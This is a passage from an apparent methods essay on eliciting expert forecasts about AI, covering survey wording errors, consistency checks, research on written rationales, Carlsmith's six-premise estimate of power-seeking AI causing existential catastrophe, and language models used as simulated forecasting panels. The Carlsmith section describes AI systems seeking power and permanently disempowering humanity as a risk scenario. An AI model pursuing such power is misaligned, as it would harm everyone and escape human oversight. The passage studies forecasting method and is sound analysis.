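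The reverse calculation is more troubling. If this panellist had answered the actual question correctly and said 23%, her probability of rapid progress would have been (23 − 20) ÷ (86 − 20), which is less than 5%. The same answer would imply a probability of 23% from someone who expected the panel to vote unanimously and correctly, and 38% from someone who expected 60% of panellists to vote "rapid" if progress was rapid and none to do so otherwise. The published average could reflect any of these beliefs.

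Nobody knows how many experts answered the question as written. The scenarios and criteria ran to more than three pages, with no reminder at the end of what the percentage was meant to measure. One superforecaster, David Mathers, has said that he misread it. The rationales quoted by Murphy et al. are about AI itself, not about how colleagues will vote. One expert calls the rapid scenario "unhinged". This suggests that many people gave their own probability of rapid progress, though someone who expected the panel to judge correctly might have written the same things. The institute can search its rationales for clues about how experts read the question.

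The institute asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count votes, so LEAP can reward accuracy. Murphy at first thought it legitimate to present the results as probabilities, provided the report said that "rapid" was only the best match of the three scenarios. Ezra Karger, Murphy's co-author on the report, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say is more useful than asking for his own opinion. Karger also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, so this one question has little effect on them.

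titotal accepts the last point but not the one about Bob. A panellist who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is 50% likely and that the panel will recognise it. Another may give the same answer in the belief that panellists will vote more or less at random. One number can't distinguish them.

The institute corrected the report in three places. The text now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. This describes the question accurately, but readers still can't tell what each expert meant by their answer.

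Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Anyone who expected less than that still had to choose "slow", and the description may have made the middle scenario seem like the cautious choice. Murphy replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. So "slow" could mean more progress than a panellist expected, or no further progress at all.

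titotal suggests asking each expert three questions instead: how probable they think each scenario is, how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel would agree with them if they turned out to be right. The organisers can score the answers to the second and third questions. A small panel could probably manage with the first two, since most of the effort goes into reading the scenarios.

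### Checks that take seconds

Organisers can ask for the same belief in two forms and compare the answers. In the table of formats, the X-ray expert gave a 50% chance that software will read more than 35% of X-rays and a 25% chance that it will read more than 65%. Half of all X-rays is midway between those values, so her quantiles imply a probability of roughly 37% that software will read most X-rays, close to the 36% she gave directly. If her direct answer were 5%, a member of staff should write to her about the mismatch.

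Applying this check to the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey reveals a gap of about ten years in the public's answers. The Institute asked about the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that AI can complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median member of the public expected 3 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling in a little over eight months. At that rate, the figure would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, but the public's median answer for the year in which eight hours became 50% likely was 2037. Experts' forecasts for the end of 2026 also implied late 2027, but they gave 2030 as the year. Superforecasters were the most consistent, with an implied date of late 2027 and a direct answer of 2028. Some respondents may have expected progress to slow sharply, and the median answers to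 two questions needn't come from the same person. Still, an organiser who saw a ten-year gap in one expert's answers would want to ask about it.

AI Impacts splits its respondents between the two forms. A panel of ten is too small for that, so each expert should answer both, preferably with other questions in between. People who remember their first answer will tend to make the second one match, so comparing the two answers is more useful for catching careless mistakes than for measuring the effect of the format.

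Software can check the order of the answers without taking any of the expert's time. The probability that something has happened by 2050 can't be lower than the probability that it has happened by 2030, yet one participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recalled seeing forecasts that broke this rule. The rule applies only to events that can't be undone. Software might read most X-rays in 2040 but fewer in 2045, after a scandal, so the wording must make clear whether the question means "at any time before" or "in" the year. Quantiles must also rise from the lowest to the highest, and checking for this would have caught the reversed and bell-shaped answers that Zhu and colleagues saw.

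None of these checks would have caught the LEAP error, because shares of a vote and probabilities both add up to 100%. The form might have caught it by asking each expert to finish the sentence "My number is the chance, or the share, of…" before typing the number. One panellist might write "experts who will vote for rapid progress" and another "AI getting that good by 2030", showing that they read the question differently. Writing ten words takes about thirty seconds, and staff can read ten such lines in a minute or two, while the panellists still remember what they meant. When the background runs to several pages, the organisers should also repeat the question directly above the answer box.

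## Whether writing out reasons makes forecasts more accurate

Organisers who ask experts for a written rationale often hope it will improve the forecasts as well as reveal misreadings, because an expert who has to explain a number should think harder about it. If so, a panel that skips the writing gets less accurate forecasts.

Accurate forecasters write somewhat better rationales than inaccurate ones, but this doesn't show that writing a rationale makes a forecast more accurate. There is much weaker evidence that a busy professor's forecast will improve when an organiser makes her write a paragraph.

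### What accurate forecasters write

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues used software to score rationales from forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency (*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, 2022). Their first dataset has 27,507 forecasts that 485 people made in 2019 through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The second has 69,263 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team whose volunteers competed in an earlier tournament between 2010 and 2015.

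One score measured whether a rationale used a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. When asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. A second forecaster used a reference class, noting that the last such launch had been in 2017, which gives a rough starting frequency. Another score measured how far the writer weighed opposing views, for example by writing "however" more often than "moreover".

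In the first dataset, accuracy correlated at 0.12 with the length of a forecaster's rationales, 0.18 with the use of reference classes and 0.20 with weighing opposing views. In the second, the correlations were 0.32 for reference classes and 0.28 for opposing views. Giving many reasons for one side predicted accuracy no better than length did.

These correlations are weak. If accuracy and length both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.12 means that the wordier of two randomly chosen forecasters is more accurate about 54% of the time. For reference classes, the figures are 56% in the first dataset and 60% in the second. The correlations also use each person's average over many rationales, typically dozens, so an official with only six paragraphs from each of ten experts would have a much poorer guide to which expert to trust.

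In the last season of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters could also tick a box to say they had considered a reference class. The ticks had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the measure that software derived from what the same people wrote. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.29). Perhaps some people ticked the box after glancing at a past case that had no effect on their forecast. To find out whether experts used a reference class, it is better to ask them to name it, which takes only a few more seconds.

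None of this shows that writing out reasons makes forecasts more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues left out rationales of fewer than ten words, so they couldn't compare people who wrote something with people who wrote nothing. A forecaster who habitually looks up past cases might do so just as often if nobody asked for an explanation.

Their figures also suggest that people can write more without becoming more accurate. In the last season, trained forecasters who worked alone averaged 46 words per rationale, or 62 if the organisers judged them on the quality of their reasoning. The two groups were almost equally accurate. Among people in teams, being judged on reasoning raised the average from 54 words to 73, and accuracy was slightly lower. The difference in accuracy between teams and people working alone was much larger, in favour of teams, though team members wrote only about nine more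 words per rationale.

### Answering for results or for reasoning

The change in incentives was part of an experiment that Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) describe in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. They randomly assigned 1,850 people in a ten-month, 137-question tournament to be held accountable for their results, their reasoning, or both. Everyone took the same training and could write justifications for their forecasts.

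Forecasters held accountable for results received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions resolved. Those held accountable for reasoning instead received a monthly score, based half on other forecasters' ratings of their written justifications and half on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating often and linking to sources. The treatment therefore involved more than asking people to write out their reasons.

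Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts in each group and calculated Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. On their scale, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst, and a 75% forecast for an event that occurs scores 0.125. They also showed the justifications to a separate set of forecasters and recorded how often readers changed their forecasts in response.

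| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led to a changed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The results and reasoning groups differed modestly in accuracy, by 0.23 standard deviations. The gap was even smaller for individual forecasters, at 0.018 Brier points, and it was no longer statistically significant when Chang and colleagues measured the absolute distance between forecasts and outcomes instead of the squared distance.

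Another group answered for neither and did much worse, scoring 0.41 against 0.28 for a group that answered for results, a difference of 0.49 standard deviations. Chang and colleagues warn that the two groups were poorly matched, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks that some kind of accountability helps. The group that answered for neither had also received no training, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because training made no detectable difference among people who answered for results.

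Judging forecasters on their reasoning rather than their results did make their justifications more useful to other people. When readers changed a forecast, they moved it in the right direction 85% of the time, and the size of the improvement didn't depend on which group had written the justification. A thousand readings of justifications from the reasoning group would lead to roughly 90 improved forecasts, compared with roughly 70 for the results group. A panel gets this benefit only if its members read one another's reasons, as they do when a group discusses its estimates before revising them.

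Individuals judged on their results and those judged on their reasoning were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the results group was more accurate on later ones. A likely explanation is that the results group learned from regular accuracy scores. The reasoning group learned how questions had resolved but didn't see its scores until the season was over. A panel forecasting AI in 2050 can't get such scores in time to learn from them. The experiment therefore gives organisers little reason to fear that judging experts on their reasoning will make forecasts on distant questions less accurate, but it doesn't suggest a gain either.

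### When explaining or adding detail does harm

Psychologists have had evidence since the 1970s that explaining why something might happen makes it seem more likely. They call this the explanation effect, and *Can Investing Diaries Be Hazardous to Your Financial Health?* (Cipriano, Jiao and Gruca, 2020) reviews the research on it. In a 1977 study by Ross and colleagues, people who had explained a possible future event judged it more likely than people who hadn't. Anderson, Lepper and Ross found in 1980 that people who had written an explanation for a belief were slower to give it up when evidence went against it. This is a concern for any panel whose members defend their forecasts in writing before they hear from each other.

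Cipriano and colleagues looked for the effect among people trading with real money. Graduate business students had to predict a film's four-week box-office takings and justify the prediction in two to four pages. They and people who hadn't done the assignment then traded securities that each paid $1 if the takings fell in a given range. For *Sleepy Hollow*, students who had predicted $30 million to $50 million held 59% of their portfolios in the matching security, compared with 25% for all other traders. The same tendency was statistically significant in 16 of 21 such comparisons across four films.

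Cipriano and colleagues interpret the lopsided portfolios as overconfidence caused by writing. But they compared people who had predicted an outcome with everyone else, many of whom presumably expected something different. A student who had made the same prediction without writing anything would also have bought more of the security for that outcome. The writing also didn't seem to hurt the students' returns much. Those whose predictions were wrong got back an average of 74 cents per dollar spent, against 71 cents for traders who hadn't done the assignment, and they did significantly worse than those traders for only one of the four films. The students also weren't randomly selected from the traders, so the earlier laboratory experiments remain the better evidence for the explanation effect.

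*Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 much larger experiments on adding detail to predictions, which Kelly and Joseph Simmons published the following year. Across the experiments, 10,895 people made 415,960 predictions about 724 professional sports games. Some people predicted only the winner, while others also predicted the final score or a detail such as how many hits each baseball team would get.

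Sports results are noisy, and the bookmakers' favourites won only 57.7% of these games. Kelly therefore counted a prediction as wise if it picked the favourite, whether or not the favourite won. People who only picked winners made wise choices 65.5% of the time, and those who predicted scores did so 63.0% of the time. The reported effect size of 0.45 is the 2.5-point difference relative to how much that difference varied from game to game. It therefore mainly shows that the harm was consistent, not that it was twice as large as the accountability gap in Chang's experiment.

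Predicting other relevant details, such as hits or a goalkeeper's saves, made people's choices of winners worse by about as much as predicting scores did. Irrelevant details had no such effect. People who first predicted the temperature outside an indoor stadium did as well at choosing winners as people who predicted nothing else, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Larger bonuses led people to report thinking harder but didn't make their choices worse.

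People who had predicted relevant details gave less weight to the two most useful facts available, the teams' records and which team was playing at home. Wise choices fell by 4.8 percentage points when both facts favoured the same team, but by only 0.9 when they favoured different teams.

An expert building a model does something close to predicting details, though predicting a detail isn't the same as writing a reason. The panellist who forecast whether software would read chest X-rays on its own had to think about accuracy, regulators and hospital budgets before she reached 36%. She may have paid less attention to a simpler fact, such as how long hospitals took to adopt earlier software. Kelly suggests predicting the general outcome first and the details afterwards. A panel can easily do this by collecting the headline probability before the inputs, then asking the expert about any large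 difference between that probability and the one the inputs imply.

Kelly also points out that detail could help people who normally give a prominent fact too much weight. AI experts may rely too much on last year's progress, or too little, and nobody knows which. It is even hard to predict whether detail will raise or lower a probability. Earlier research found that spelling out the ways an event could happen makes it seem more likely, but six studies in *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found that it can often make the event seem less likely.

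### Reasons against one's own answer

In the most encouraging experiments, people listed reasons both for and against their possible answers. Volunteers in *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that the answer they picked was correct. They answered ten questions without listing reasons, then ten more for which they first listed every reason they could find for and against each answer. The second set took about three minutes a question.

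Without the lists, their average confidence was 72.0%, but they were right only 62.9% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9.1 points. With the lists, confidence fell to 69.7% and the share of correct answers rose to 66.9%, which reduced overconfidence to 2.8 points. More than half of the improvement came from the extra correct answers, although that rise on its own could have been due to chance.

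A second experiment, with 200 volunteers, tested which reasons mattered. Each person chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then gave a probability.

| Reasons requested | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One against it | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

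Only asking for a reason against the answer significantly improved calibration, and the fall in overconfidence with that request was by itself too small to rule out chance. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people already think of supporting reasons without prompting, so writing one down adds nothing. When they asked for one reason in favour and one against, the reason against was often just a qualification of the reason in favour.

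Of these studies, the experiment in the first row comes closest to directly testing an ordinary short rationale. An expert with five minutes to explain a forecast of 40% will mostly write down reasons for 40%, and this experiment suggests that doing so won't make the forecast much more or less accurate. There is better evidence for asking experts to briefly give the best reason their forecast might be wrong, which also takes less time than writing a paragraph.

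People also find it harder to give a reason against their own answer. Of the 66 people whom Koriat and colleagues asked for one, eleven wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The analysis excluded these eleven, but the result was still significant with them included. A panel's organisers should still check that each expert has written an objection.

*Categorical Confidence*, a later study of the same problem, suggests that the improvement may have come from people taking the request for contradicting reasons as a hint to lower their probabilities. Most people are overconfident on such quizzes, so taking the hint would improve their calibration even if they were no better at judging what they know.

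On a question with two possible answers, becoming less confident means moving towards 50%. That makes sense for someone who is unsure about the Sabines, but it may make a forecast of a rare catastrophe worse. An expert who gives human extinction a 0.1% chance might raise it to 1% after having to write a reason against that view. The quiz experiments can't show whether the new figure is more accurate.

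### From next month to 2050

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions that resolved within about a year, and much of it from questions that resolved far sooner. The 2019 tournament questions stayed open for an average of 97 days. The film markets lasted about six weeks, most of Kelly's games were no more than a few days away, and the quiz questions already had answers. Chang and colleagues think their results are most relevant to forecasts 12 to 24 months ahead.

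Using a reference class is probably the forecasting habit that carries over least well to long-term AI questions. A forecaster asked about missile tests can count the earlier ones, and most people would count roughly the same events. For AGI, the answer can depend mostly on which past years the forecaster counts, as it does with Laplace's law. Mentioning past cases in a rationale is therefore weaker evidence of the forecaster's skill, though it is still useful to readers to know which cases were used. Superforecasters often used reference classes in the Good Judgment data, yet superforecasters have underestimated AI progress.

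Weighing opposing views seems more likely to help with long-range forecasts, because it doesn't depend on having a good set of past cases. But it hardly changed either side's views in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, and nobody will know for decades whether the participants were right to keep them.

A large panel such as LEAP could at least run the missing short-range experiment, since some of its questions resolve within about a year. Its organisers could ask each expert to write reasons for a random half of those questions and give only numbers for the rest, so that differences in skill between experts would largely cancel out. They could also ask experts for an objection to their own forecast on some of the questions with reasons, to test whether the 1980 quiz result holds for AI experts making real forecasts.

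## Shorter substitutes for a full written rationale

A typed paragraph takes an expert about five minutes and probably does little for accuracy, so organisers have good reason to seek something quicker. Some experts won't write one anyway. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help ransomware gangs. According to the count in *Scalable Delphi*, their rationales averaged 234 characters (about 40 words), and they left 13% of the boxes blank.

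### One line at a time

Forty words from an expert can be useful if the organisers choose what those words should cover. The expert who gave a 36% chance that software will read most routine chest X-rays on its own by 2040 might answer four one-line prompts like this.

| Prompt | Her answer | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| What is your main reason? | "Hospitals can't hire enough radiologists." | How many points the shortage is worth |
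| What is the best reason you might be wrong? | "One missed cancer in the news could freeze approvals." | Whether the 36% already allows for this |
| Which past cases did you use? | "Earlier hospital software, which took 10 to 20 years to spread." | How far she moved away from them |
| What would change your mind? | "A regulator letting software sign off abnormal scans." | How far her number would move |

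Ten words take about thirty seconds to type, plus thinking time. All four answers would take three or four minutes, which is most of the time it takes to write a paragraph, so an organiser with only a minute has to choose. Asking for the reason against has the best evidence of improving the forecast, though the evidence is modest. For a question about 2050, the last prompt is probably the most useful, since readers can watch for the event long before the question resolves.

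That answer becomes much more informative with numbers attached. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, which describes work by Rajashree Agrawal and a colleague, suggests asking for three. The expert says how likely the event is, what she would forecast if it happened, and what she would forecast if it didn't. These imply an overall probability:

overall forecast = P(event) × forecast if it happens + P(no event) × forecast if it doesn't

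In the post's example, an expert who starts at 10% arrives at 13% this way. She would get that result if she gave the crux a 20% chance of being true, and the outcome a 45% chance if it is true and a 5% chance if it isn't, since 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.13. The expert has learned that her first answer didn't fit her other beliefs, and readers have a crux they can argue about.

Organisers can rank several cruxes by mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning the answer to a crux would reduce uncertainty about the forecast. The crux above scores 0.13 bits. An event with only a 1% chance of happening scores about 0.02 bits, even if it would raise the forecast from about 12% to 90%.

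### A vote and a confidence rating

More than 80 economists vote on short statements about policy for the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* and its European counterpart, and they can add a comment or a link. The Center publishes each economist's confidence in their vote and weights the results by it. Voting without a comment probably takes a minute or two.

In May 2026 the center asked its US panel whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Almost two-thirds of responses, weighted by confidence, were "uncertain", according to Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). An economist might vote "uncertain" because she thinks the chance is about 50%, because she hasn't studied the subject, or because she can't tell how large a "substantial" increase is. The center defines a substantial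 effect as one large enough to matter for the behaviour involved, but economists could still disagree about how large that is.

The confidence rating should help to separate the first economist from the second, but it has no units. One person may use "very confident" to describe her expertise, and another to describe the strength of the evidence. A small panel that already collects probabilities could instead ask, "How many points might your answer move if you spent another day on it?" This would distinguish an expert whose estimate of 50% might move by five points from one whose estimate of 50% might move by thirty.

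### Reasons from some of the panel

Organisers can also collect numbers from everyone and reasons from a few. If a paragraph takes five minutes to write, asking only the experts with the highest and lowest of ten estimates takes ten minutes of expert time per question instead of fifty. This preserves the arguments for the extreme views and will often reveal a misreading. But if seven of the ten experts misread the question in the same way, most of them will be in the middle, and the organisers will hear from at most two of them.

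Asking randomly chosen experts for their reasons is better at catching a shared mistake than asking the outliers. If three of ten experts have misread a question, a random three will include at least one of them 71% of the time. If only one has misread it, the chance is 30%, and asking the outliers may work better. A sensible compromise is to ask the experts with the highest and lowest probabilities and one from the middle. Organisers should choose whom to ask after the probabilities are in, so that nobody picks a number because it will be easy to defend.

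Experts can also save time by speaking their reasons instead of writing them. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so a two-minute voice message contains about 300 words, three times as many as the average LEAP rationale. If the expert speaks on a call instead, a staff member can ask what a phrase like "most hospitals" meant before the expert forgets. The expert should still check the transcript for wrong names and figures.

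Recording spoken reasons instead of asking for written ones shifts work from the experts to the organisers. Ten experts who each talk for two minutes on each of six questions produce about 18,000 words, and spoken answers are rambling and rarely include sources. Some experts may also say less when they know they are being recorded.

A single summary for the whole group, such as Samotsvety's remarks on its AGI forecast, requires no writing from the experts. Organisers can make it more useful by putting forecasters' labels beside each argument, as in "F1 and F4 expect a war over Taiwan to slow progress". Each panellist then needs a couple of minutes to check that no one else's view has been attributed to them.

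### Six numbers instead of an essay

Decomposition asks the expert for several probabilities whose product is the forecast, as in the X-ray model. The best-known example in AI is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

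| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
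| Some deployed systems seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A reader can learn a good deal from these six numbers without any prose. Carlsmith most doubts the third and fifth premises. He puts the chance of trillion-dollar damage at 14%, nearly three times the chance of catastrophe. A reader who is certain that developers will be able to build such systems by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100% and get about an 8% chance of catastrophe.

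Readers can't learn from the numbers alone what should change them. Carlsmith explains that he puts 35% against trillion-dollar damage partly because he expects smaller failures to serve as a warning first. An official who reads this knows to raise the 65% probability of that damage if smaller failures occur and governments ignore them.

Small changes to the individual probabilities can also change the overall estimate substantially. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives an overall estimate of 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood, and by May 2022 it had risen above 10%.

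Filling in a ready-made chain might take an expert ten minutes, including reading the definitions, which is about as long as giving one number and writing a paragraph to explain it. Writing a good chain takes far longer, so organisers should write it before the panel meets.

### What other people put in the same chain

Carlsmith's outside reviewers gave their own probabilities for the premises. The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to do the same, and Carlsmith described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares the superforecasters' medians with the probabilities given by three of the reviewers: the philosopher David Wallace, an anonymous reader and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

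| | Wallace | Anonymous | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can build it | 10% | 90% | 77% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe version much harder | 30% | 80% | 75% | 58% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 95% | 10% | 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 75% | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | no answer | 70% | 98% | 40% |
| Product | 2% | 2% | 44% | 0.2% |
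| Overall forecast | 2% | 2% | 65% | 1% |

Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2%, but for different reasons, which the numbers alone would not show. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build such systems by 2070, while the anonymous reviewer thought someone would but expected people to prevent a disaster on that scale. So news of a sudden advance in AI should alarm Wallace much more than the reviewer.

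Overall answers ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares, who works on AI risk). Soares also rearranged the chain instead of filling it in as it stood. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes this difficulty in general terms. Two people may think with different basic concepts, so questions that seem redundant to one are separate and essential to the other. It suggests having each person fill in the other's chain and then discussing the differences.

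The superforecasters' results show why even a good chain of premises needs some written explanation. Good Judgment's data originally listed one forecaster's answer to several questions as 0.01%. After reading that person's written review, Carlsmith changed these entries to, for example, "no answer" and "less than 0.5%". Another forecaster had given two sets of numbers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. Carlsmith regarded the last premise as largely a matter of ethics. A reader might take the superforecasters' 40% on that premise as optimism about preventing harm, but some of them may have thought that a world run by AI could still be good.

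### Do long chains push the answer down?

Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, so any bias must come from the numbers people supply or from routes to the outcome that the chain leaves out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the resulting error the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman quotes the argument and replies to it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

Yudkowsky first objects that people don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages coming true. For example, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, the world has probably handled them badly, and the next failure is more likely than it seems today. People also forget that an outcome can happen without every listed stage. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. Six stages at 80% each give a combined probability of 26%,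 and ten give 11%.

When an expert splits a forecast into stages, the probability of each stage may need to be high, as in the 2016 Republican primary. In late March, prediction markets gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that this required about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Someone who had read about overconfidence might have hesitated to write down either figure.

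Kaufman had used a chain to estimate the chance that doctors could one day revive a frozen body, and Yudkowsky had called it an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that there was only one plausible route to revival. He accepted that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier stages, and that an early version had inconsistently put 75% on failure for "other reasons". But he thought people estimate better with stages than without. Businesses routinely use stages to estimate how many website visitors will become customers. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a business can measure each stage with thousands of visitors, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

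In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects that the estimate depends on whether one lists the steps to catastrophe, as Carlsmith does, or the steps to lasting safety. A cautious person who puts 80% on each of six steps would get a 26% chance of catastrophe from the first list. The second list would give a 26% chance of safety, and so a 74% chance of catastrophe.

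Dependence between the steps adds to the difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Murray, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Two steps that each have a 50% chance of happening have a 25% chance of both happening if they are independent, and a 50% chance if they always happen together. Going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from 10 to 45. Participants in the workshop behind the report also worried that a detailed model with poor data gives a false sense of accuracy.

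Kokotajlo's answers are consistent with the objection, since his six probabilities multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is also five times the product of their medians, but a product of medians needn't match anyone's view. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak test, because he was used to the six-premise version and had deliberately made the numbers consistent.

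Carlsmith accepts that the chain of premises misses some routes to catastrophe and would add a percentage point or two to the total for them. He also warns that asking for the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to go wrong. For a small panel, the simplest protection is still to ask for the overall probability first, as Kelly suggested for other reasons, and then to use only three or four premises, with a line for catastrophe happening "some other way".

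### Language models as panellists

A language model can also answer the questions itself and give a written reason for every number. In *Scalable Delphi*, first released in February 2026, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz used models in place of an entire panel. Five copies of a model each received the same evidence and a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. They followed the Delphi method, and another copy acted as mediator, summarising the answers between rounds.

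Lorenz and Fritz first tested the personas on cybersecurity benchmarks because the risks themselves have no known answers to check against. They hid one AI system's success rate on a set of tasks and asked for an estimate, given a description of the system and other systems' results. On three benchmarks, estimates from the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the real results at 0.91 to 0.98 (0.87 to 0.95 in the paper's first version). The average error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results.

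This result is impressive, but the task is much easier than forecasting AI in 2050 because the models had access to similar systems' results. When the researchers hid the systems' names and the benchmark's description, the correlation fell to between −0.40 and 0.30.

Researchers also used language models to repeat three studies that had used human experts. In one study of the chance that criminals with AI help could develop malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by an average of 5 percentage points, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Agreement was worse on open-ended quantities and distant dates. One such quantity was the number of ransomware groups that would be active if criminals had the most capable AI in the study, compared with ten without AI. The human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. In a study of sea-level rise, the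 two models' estimates for 2300 under high warming differed by a factor of 2.6.

Barrett and colleagues, who ran the original ransomware study, had also tried simulated experts, which predicted significantly less help from AI than the human experts did. So a simulated panel can look more or less worried than the real one, depending on the model used.

The personas add less variety than their job titles suggest. On the ransomware questions, different personas on one model gave first estimates 2.4 points apart, and discussion narrowed the gap to 0.5. The same persona on two models gave estimates 4.8 points apart at first and 4.4 after discussion. An organiser who wants a second opinion should therefore use a second model rather than count each persona as a separate expert.

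Models' stated uncertainty is also unreliable. In the benchmark tests, the personas' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also found severe overconfidence, and no consistent improvement when the models reasoned more.

The main advantage of using AI models is that it saves time and money. Repeating the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 took about eleven minutes and $11, while a three-round human Delphi study typically takes three or four months. But Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when AI systems estimate the risks of AI, especially if future systems can detect what the estimates are for. Officials may also trust a human panel more, even if the models forecast equally well.

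Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary short-term questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind. Their ability on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, is less certain. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on these questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought models were still behind top superforecasters on them. Every premise after the first in Carlsmith's chain is a conditional question.

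Both human and machine forecasters have been particularly weak at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one by then. This is a reason not to use models' forecasts to overrule an expert panel, though it doesn't show how accurate models will be about 2050.

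### Interviewing, summarising and drafting

Models can also help human experts explain their reasoning. Most simply, a model can interview the expert for two or three minutes, asking follow-up questions such as "What would make you double that?" A good interviewer finds the expert's cruxes, and the evidence on whether models can do this is mixed. In a blind comparison at a 2023 forecasting conference, people rated crux questions from a specially trained GPT-3.5 as more informative on average than those from human participants. *The promise of conditional forecasting* cautions that this was a very small test.

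Models do badly at predicting their own cruxes. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each, and 15 events about 30 times each. They then looked for factual questions on which a model's forecasts disagreed and whose answers might have changed its conclusion. The cruxes that models named in advance matched these questions less often than a random shuffle would. For one game, a model predicted that free throws would matter, but its forecasts disagreed about matters such as how often one team had forced errors in an earlier match.

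A factor can be important to every forecast without causing any disagreement, so the reasons the models gave in advance weren't necessarily bad. The experiment didn't involve human experts, but it suggests that an interviewer model should ask the expert for her cruxes before offering its own.

A summary can mislead a panel, as the ransomware study in *Scalable Delphi* shows. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, but its wording was ambiguous. Four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, while the human experts all worked from $550,000.

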